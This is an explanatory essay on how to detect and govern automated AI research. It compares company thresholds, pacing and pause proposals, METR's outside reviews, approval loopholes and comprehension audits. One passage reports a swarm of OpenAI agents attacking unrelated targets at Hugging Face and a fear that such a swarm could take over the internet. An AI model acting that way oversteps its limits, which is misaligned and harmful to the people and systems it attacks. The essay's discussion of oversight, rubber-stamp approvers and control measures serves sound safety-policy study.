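In 2025, OpenAI found that o3 did not meet the condition because completing well-specified coding tasks falls short of the work of a competent research assistant. That gap has since narrowed. By September 2026, OpenAI had announced that it had an AI research intern, and by October its agents were completing almost half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. OpenAI could no longer rule out its best agents for the reason it gave in 2025.

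The High threshold is defined by impact rather than job title, so the announcement about the intern wasn't a finding under the framework. OpenAI's survey of its researchers gives a rough estimate of that impact. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the most advanced coding agents. A team of ten would therefore be about as happy with six people and the agents as with ten people without them. This makes the agents worth about four people to those six, or two-thirds of a colleague each. The threshold requires the equivalent of one very good engineer each.

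This estimate is crude because the question was hypothetical, some of those colleagues would be worth more than a mid-career engineer, and the researchers weren't comparing against 2024, the framework's baseline. But it suggests that OpenAI's agents were closer to the threshold than the o3 results implied. It also addresses impact, which PaperBench doesn't measure.

### Evidence from inside the company

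Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, which offer evidence beyond benchmarks and surveys. They stress that no metric is reliable alone and that combinations matter more. For example, if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, that is much more worrying than either change by itself.

Several of the metrics directly concern autonomy. The one that requires the least work is a permission list, which records what AI systems may do with different levels of human approval, including none. Companies would have to collect the permissions from every team and keep the list up to date. Chan and colleagues would also survey staff each time the company makes a high-stakes decision, such as starting a large training run, to find out how AI was involved and how closely people supervised it.

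The company could also measure how researchers spend their time, using tracking software instead of asking people to remember. If the researchers at the sorted-text company used to spend 25 hours a week on code and now spend three, AI has probably taken over most of that work, whatever they believe about their productivity. The software would raise privacy problems, and it wouldn't distinguish a researcher who is reading an agent's report from one who has left it open.

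The most informative metric is probably also the most laborious. A company would go back over its agents' past work and compare the defect rate in work that people had reviewed closely with the rate in work they had hardly reviewed. If the sorted-text company finds defects in 12% of unreviewed analyses and 3% of reviewed ones, its agents still need people to check their work. If both rates are 3%, either the agents no longer need the reviewers or the reviewers aren't catching anything. The company can find out which by planting some flaws and seeing whether the reviewers catch them.

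Chan and colleagues also suggest experiments that compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same tasks. If people working with AI do better than AI alone, and the people's only role is to check the AI's work, the result shows that human oversight still improves that work. The result is not evidence about oversight if the people and the AI divide up the tasks.

Some other metrics are easy to calculate but hard to interpret. One is the share of research spending that goes on computing power, which should rise as AI replaces staff. A company that spends $70 million on computing and $30 million on researchers has a share of 70%. If chip prices double and the company buys the same number of chips, the share rises to 82% without any automation. Headcount has a similar weakness, because a company can keep hiring while its agents take over the work.

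Companies already hold most of this information, or could collect it. Chan and colleagues expect developers to publish strong benchmark results voluntarily, since such results help with marketing and recruitment. A threshold creates the opposite incentive, because a strong result may oblige the developer to do something expensive. That is a good reason to prefer records the company keeps for other purposes, such as access settings, over tests it designs to decide whether the threshold applies.

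### Who decides

In every case so far, the developer has officially decided whether its own model met the condition. OpenAI's advisory group judged o3, and Anthropic judged each of its Claude models. Developers have the best evidence and understand it best, but they also bear the burden of a positive finding. Anthropic has let METR check its reasoning several times in 2026, under terms that varied a lot.

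| What METR examined | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| R&D section of the February report | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Could veto the review or redact it, and did neither |
| Claude Opus 5.5 before release, September | Ten business days of access to the model, among other evidence | Could review and edit METR's summary |
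| Misalignment section of the August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Could veto the review or redact it, and did neither |
| R&D section of the August report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |

An outside test can leave the official question open, as METR's work on Opus 5.5 did. METR (2026) tried the model on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It wanted to know whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the company was developing the model, and whether using the model would do so now. These questions are very close to those in Anthropic's policy, but METR said it was not verifying compliance with any specific threshold. According to Mowshowitz, the system card that included METR's summary put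 the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. Within six weeks, most of METR's team put it at about two times.

The terms on vetoes have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that included a veto, and they expected different terms in future. METR had said in its review of the February report that it wanted to move away from vetoes, which are worse than redactions because readers may never learn that a critical review existed. But as METR's access grew, so did the amount it couldn't publish. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review of the February report, which relied on fairly little private evidence. METR's assessment in November was much deeper, but METR had to leave out most of what it had found most informative.

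A public body could see that evidence without publishing it. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes results on simplified AI research tasks. The institute also tested the autonomy of o3 and o4-mini before their release. But these tests will saturate like the others, and they can't show how much a company's research depends on its agents. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to set up confidential reporting on matters such as AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the division of computing power, and possibly to publish only industry-wide totals. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

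Confidential reporting is better than subpoenas for routine oversight, because a subpoena produces evidence only once and someone has to keep checking whether the threshold has been met. An outside evaluator could then make its own yes-or-no finding on the exact wording of the threshold, and a government office could see the evidence that the public can't. The developer would still supply nearly all the evidence, so the office would also need the power to check whether anything was missing.

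## How much autonomy pause and pacing proposals make the trigger

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds bind only the companies that wrote them. Campaigners, researchers and some AI executives want rules for the whole industry, either to stop AI development or to slow it down, which supporters call "pacing". Automated AI research is a central worry in these proposals, but few of them would take effect only once AI can do the research alone.

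### Two strict rules from 2024

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, has the strictest rule, that no AI should improve AI. If the rule is taken literally, an AI system can break it without any autonomy. If a researcher at the sorted-text company asks a chatbot to repair the sorting program, and the next model is better as a result, AI has helped to improve AI. Leading developers already go far beyond what this rule allows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

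Under such a rule, nobody has to measure how independent the AI was, but the rule still has to define "AI", because researchers were using programs to search for good training settings long before chatbots could write code.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a milder rule in Beijing in 2024. Under this rule, which Bodkin and colleagues quote, AI must not "be able to" copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This makes autonomy the trigger. Approval and assistance are separate requirements, since a manager who signs off on an agent's finished training plan has approved it but hasn't helped.

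The words "be able to" are harder to interpret. If they refer to permission, a company can comply by making its agents wait for a person's approval. If they refer to skill, a company breaks the rule as soon as it builds a system that could work without people, however closely it supervises that system.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Automated research is the reason for the statement, but the statement doesn't define "automated" or set a trigger for slowing down. It asks only for the ability to slow down. This vagueness probably helped it attract signatures,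 because people who disagree about when to slow down can still agree that it should be possible.

Anthropic's chief executive went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for companies to improve their models more slowly but adds that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Neither reason depends on AI doing research without people, and the second isn't about research.

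The essay proposes embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, having companies in democratic countries agree on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Autonomy is part of the motive for these proposals, but none of them uses it as a trigger.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, recommends a much longer delay. In its scenario *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues 2026, introduction). The plan delays a level of capability. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) likewise define pacing as controlling when developers build AI "above a specified capability level". A model could exceed such a level while people still choose every experiment.

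*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), by two members of the same group, proposes a rule that doesn't require measuring models. It would limit the share of computing power that a company may spend on making its models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the difference goes to serving customers. An independent auditor would verify the company's figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is probably not enough. The cap applies equally to experiments run by people and by agents, so it doesn't depend on how autonomous the agents are. The auditor would instead have to decide which experiments count as capabilities research, and many safety experiments also make models more useful.

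On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, so this proposal doesn't use autonomy either. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower figure. But a better scaffold can let a model complete much longer projects alone without changing its perplexity.

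Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is about right if each company accepts its own safeguards, but too harsh if an independent party must accept them at each step.

Legislators also have to choose between these kinds of rule. In the US Congress, Representative George Whitesides has introduced a bill on monitoring self-improving AI. Monitoring, like other light measures, can begin on a looser definition than a halt. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the White House has also backed embedded evaluators in an agreement called the Accord on Super Intelligence. Evaluators inside the companies could supply the evidence that any later trigger would need.

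### A speed limit instead of a threshold

In his second essay, from November, Amodei asks for a federal law that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Since the law should prevent full autonomy, its trigger has to come before that point. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks models can't yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but may be able to soon.

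The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable frontier model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

The effect depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose the research for the next model would take 120 days with the old model's help. The table shows how long the research would take if the company switches to the new model as soon as the rules allow.

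| Speed of research with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 100 days | 102 days | 110 days | 115 days |
| 2 times as fast | 60 days | 67 days | 90 days | 105 days |
| 10 times as fast | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days | 93 days |

A 14-day wait barely slows research when the new model helps a little, but it doubles research time when the model makes research ten times as fast. A 90-day wait makes that faster research take almost eight times as long. The rule has the most effect when the danger is greatest, and it can be applied without deciding whether the AI is autonomous.

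This protection weakens in the next round, because the "old" model is then the one that makes research ten times as fast. If the following generation takes the same amount of research, that model can finish it in 12 days, which is shorter than even a 14-day wait for the newer model. A company could also release many small updates, none of them "significantly more capable" than the last. The law would therefore need to require a comparison between each model and one from, say, six months earlier, as well as its immediate predecessor.

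Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to at least January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and the delay had no published trigger. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

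### The argument for an early trigger

Those who want a trigger well before full autonomy rely on four premises:

1. AI can greatly speed up AI research while people still do part of it.
2. Faster progress leaves less time to develop safeguards, whoever is making the decisions.
3. Developers and governments take a long time to notice that AI has reached a threshold and to respond.
4. AI could go from doing most of the research to doing all of it in less time than that.

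If all four are true, a rule that waits for AI to work alone could take effect too late to help.

There is good evidence that AI research speeds up while people are still involved. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks doubled while people still directed the research. Constantin reports that Google DeepMind also credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Whether this leaves less time for safety depends on whether safety research speeds up as much.

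The claim that the response would be slow is also well supported. METR studied Anthropic from the inside and still couldn't say confidently whether the pace of progress had doubled. Clymer and colleagues thought most of their recommended safeguards would take more than two years to prepare. Acceleration makes such delays worse. If AI progresses three times as fast as before, a safeguard that takes a year to build will be ready only after three years' worth of progress at the old pace.

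The premise about a sudden last step is the least certain. *AI 2027* puts only five months between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher, but it describes a hypothetical scenario. A shortage of chips, or one kind of research judgement that is hard to automate, could stretch the gap to years. But policymakers can't count on a long gap, and the other three premises are enough to justify preparing safeguards and monitoring before AI becomes fully autonomous.

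Whether halting early is justified depends mainly on how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. That is longer than America's lead over China, so Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Someone who expects full automation in two years can wait for a threshold if safety research needs only one year, but not if it needs ten.

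### The argument for a late trigger

The case for waiting also has four premises:

1. Early signs of automation often appear without any disaster following.
2. A halt delays the benefits of AI.
3. A halt that looks unnecessary loses public support and helps whoever ignores it.
4. Time spent on safety research is worth more when researchers can study models similar to the dangerous ones.

A rule that stopped development once AI wrote most of a company's code would already have stopped all three leading companies. Opponents would call that a false alarm. Supporters could reply that the danger builds gradually, so the lack of a disaster so far doesn't show the alarm was false. Both sides can cite the same facts, which is one reason to agree beforehand on what would count as a false alarm.

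The benefits lost to a pause could be large. Amodei, whose father died a few years before doctors learned to cure his disease, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, many people who would otherwise have lived would die during a long pause.

Loss of support matters because a trigger works only if companies and governments obey it. Amodei calls even six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that loses its lead by stopping for a false alarm will be reluctant to stop again.

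The first three premises are partly about how to weigh two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real when the alarm goes off, *M* the harm that a halt would then prevent, and *F* the cost of an unnecessary halt. Halting is worthwhile if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If *M* is 50 times *F*, a halt makes sense whenever *p* is above about 2%. If *M* is only twice *F*, *p* has to be above a third. People who expect a halt to prevent extinction will therefore accept many false alarms. Those who expect rivals to ignore the halt won't, because it would then prevent little harm. *F* should also include the chance that people ignore the next alarm.

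Amodei rejected the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 because he thought researchers couldn't have made good use of the time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well, so researchers had little to learn from them about controlling later systems. This is a reasonable argument against pausing in 2023, but it no longer supports delaying a pause, because Amodei now considers current models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong.

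Starting with light measures and adding heavier ones later fits both arguments better than using one trigger for everything. Records, outside evaluators and a short waiting period do little harm if the alarm is false, and they give governments a better chance of recognising when a halt is justified. This approach doesn't fit Lifland's view that safety needs many years, because on that view the heavy measures are already due.

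### A halt at two months

A May 2026 LessWrong post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is far too late. The threshold's lagging indicator is a fivefold acceleration that lasts for several months. Taking "several" to mean six, the post calculates that OpenAI could make about three years' worth of progress before it had to stop. The correct figure is 2.5 years, but the argument still holds, especially since the acceleration probably wouldn't stop at fivefold. At double the old pace, the factor in Anthropic's policy, six months would produce one year's worth of progress. The post also dismisses the leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, as too late.

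The post also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a "generational improvement", so nobody could show that the threshold had been met. Even for pretraining efficiency, the best-measured trend, Epoch AI's 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, roughly a factor of three. The post slightly overstates the problem when it suggests that such uncertainty might already hide a fivefold acceleration. An error that affects the old and new pace equally doesn't hide a change between them, and a factor of three is smaller than a factor of five. But recent gains have come largely from later stages of training, which researchers measure less precisely.

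OpenAI's framework also has an exception, which the post calls an escape hatch. If a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must acknowledge this publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions do restrict OpenAI, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the last one.

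The post instead proposes that an independent body should order a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. The reasoning is that a good researcher working without AI takes about two months to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, will accept. The number is admittedly arbitrary, but the author cares more about making a concrete commitment in advance.

This trigger is much clearer than OpenAI's, and it measures something close to autonomy, because agents take METR's tests without human help. But the post's estimate that the industry had roughly two years to prepare depends on what "two months" means. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026 and doubling every 3.5 months, as the post assumes, horizons would reach 330 hours in a little over 15 months. Two years fits better if the two months include nights and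 weekends, which come to about 1,460 hours. METR's November figures also point to the earlier date, since horizons that start at a 40-hour working week and double every 3.6 months would reach 330 hours in about 11 months.

It would also be hard to check, because an evaluator would probably have to estimate how long most of the tasks take humans, as with METR's longest existing tasks. A company that doesn't want to stop could dispute many of these estimates.

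A two-month horizon is also different from the ability to write a NeurIPS paper. METR supplies the task and usually a way to score it, whereas a researcher writing a paper has to find a question worth asking. Concrete thresholds in general have this problem. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. Still, a measurable threshold that tracks the danger somewhat imperfectly is a better trigger for a halt than an exact one that nobody can apply.

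One commenter on the post wanted to stop immediately. They argued that each new model brings superintelligence closer, so a later pause would have to be stricter and would be harder to achieve. They added that society has barely begun to adopt the AI that already exists. If people gradually hand over influence as they adopt it, today's models may be enough to cause serious trouble, and the resulting concentration of power could make a pause harder still. The commenter also didn't trust companies or countries to keep a promise to stop later. The author agreed that stopping now would be ideal, but thought people would accept a future line more readily than one that applied today.

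That is a sound political reason for a later line, but it doesn't address the concern about trust, because a promise is easy to make when it won't have to be kept for a year. The promise would be more credible if the independent body were set up, with the power to order a halt, before any model came near the line.

### One person who approves everything

Suppose the Beijing rule becomes law as a rule about permission. The sorted-text company's agents can now choose, run and judge experiments without help. The company keeps one employee, who approves a list of 300 planned experiments every Monday without reading it. Its lawyers can argue that every experiment had explicit human approval, and that the employee's spelling corrections to the list count as assistance.

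Companies can end up here in good faith, because people who set the goals and check only the exceptions may sincerely believe that they are in charge. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, as writing that researchers were losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. They also quote Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who placed Anthropic on the third step of a scale of AI adoption and "pushing toward 4". On the fourth step, Claude starts most of the agents itself, hundreds or thousands run at once, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception".

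The loophole doesn't affect every rule equally.

| Rule | Role of AI's autonomy in research | Would one approver keep the company below the line? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI improving AI (ControlAI) | None, since any help counts | No |
| No self-improvement without human approval and assistance (Beijing) | It is the trigger | Yes, if the rule is about permission and token help counts as assistance |
| Waiting period for new frontier models (Amodei) | It is what the rule should prevent | No |
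| Cap on computing power for capabilities research (Larsen and Dean) | None | No |
| Safeguards before each capability threshold (OpenAI) | None | No |
| Halt at a two-month time horizon (the LessWrong post) | The test measures it, on tasks that people supply | No, because agents take the test alone |

A company can use a human approver to avoid a rule only if the rule depends on what the company lets its agents do. A rule based on what the agents could do alone can't be avoided this way, but it requires testing their ability. The waiting period and the computing cap avoid both problems because they apply regardless of autonomy, but they also slow down companies whose researchers really are in control.

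A legislator who wants to protect human control can't ignore autonomy, so the law needs some way to tell whether the approver matters.

### Informed decisions and the absent approver

The simplest remedy is to count an approval only if the approver knew what the experiment was for, what the alternatives were and what could go wrong. This rule would limit research to a speed that people can follow. If learning this much takes half an hour per experiment, one person can approve 80 in a 40-hour week. The sorted-text company would need four people for its 300 experiments, and 375 people if its agents started running 30,000.

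The company could get around this by asking for fewer, larger approvals. It might present all 30,000 experiments as one "research programme" and have a well-informed person spend half an hour on the decision. The law would therefore have to limit how much work a single approval can cover, perhaps by computing power. It would also have to require someone to check what the approver knew, which is difficult when the agents wrote the briefing.

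Another remedy is to take the approver away and see what changes. The company could run 50 small projects as usual and 50 similar ones in which a program clicks "approve". If 41 projects succeed with the person and 40 without, the person adds almost nothing to the results, and a regulator should treat the research as autonomous. The program is essential because without it the agents would stop and wait for approval, and the company could claim that they can't work without people.

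This test measures help well but is poor at measuring control. Suppose the approver would stop one project in a thousand because it was dangerous. A sample of 50 projects would have only about a 5% chance of including such a case (1 − 0.999^50), so the test would almost certainly miss the most valuable thing the approver does. The test also lets agents do research unsupervised, so regulators should restrict it to small models with no access to the company's main systems.

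### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose that companies prove their staff understand the work. They argue that approval without understanding is meaningless, and that companies can't really comply with the Beijing statement if their staff lack that understanding. They build on a proposal by Lin and colleagues, who suggest that human oversight becomes empty below a certain level of understanding, and that staff should show they are above that level through regular checks done without AI's help.

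In a comprehension audit, independent auditors with access to the company pick a "contribution", such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may include the work of hundreds of agents. The auditors study it without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, with too little notice for them to learn the material from scratch. The meeting resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. The staff may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or compose answers.

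In the example of sorting text by difficulty, the auditors might ask why the company measured difficulty by sentence length, how the program handles documents in several languages, and what the team did when one run gave an odd result. Staff must understand the design, code and process in depth and be familiar with the results. They don't have to explain the model's internal behavior, because nobody in the field could. The group passes if, for each important point, at least one member can answer the auditors' questions, counting only what the group understood when it approved the work.

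If the group fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution, including internal use, until the staff show they have filled the gaps. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. A failure shouldn't count against anyone in a performance review, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

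Auditors would examine only a sample. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 25% would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits per quarter a modest burden, which seems right for a company with thousands of staff. But even if all 17 contributions pass, the overall failure rate could still be as high as about 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

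Some evidence suggests that understanding needs protecting. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while reviewers made fewer comments per line. They also cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at debugging. Comments per line are a weak sign of understanding, since cleaner code needs fewer comments, and learning a library is a much smaller task than running a research project. No company appears to have tried the audits.

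A pass also doesn't show that people did the research. Agents could choose the question, run the experiments and write the conclusions, and a diligent employee could then study it all and answer every audit question well. The audit would miss this case if the rule is meant to detect research done without people, but it would test the right thing if the rule is meant to ensure that people understand the work well enough to notice a problem and stop it. The audit would also limit speed to some extent, because agents couldn't get far ahead of what staff have time to learn.

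The test might eventually become impossible to pass. If agents start to produce methods that no employee can follow, all important contributions will fail, and the company will have to stop releasing them. Some would call that a false alarm, particularly if the methods are safe and useful. For anyone who wants a pause before people lose control, the point where employees can no longer follow the methods is a reasonable place for it.

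The absence test and the comprehension audit therefore work better together. A regulator could presume that a company has crossed the threshold once its agents get equally good results when nobody approves their work. The company could rebut that only by showing, through audits and planted flaws, that its approvers understand the research and reject bad proposals. The employee who signs the list every Monday would fail both tests, so keeping them would not help the company stay below the threshold.
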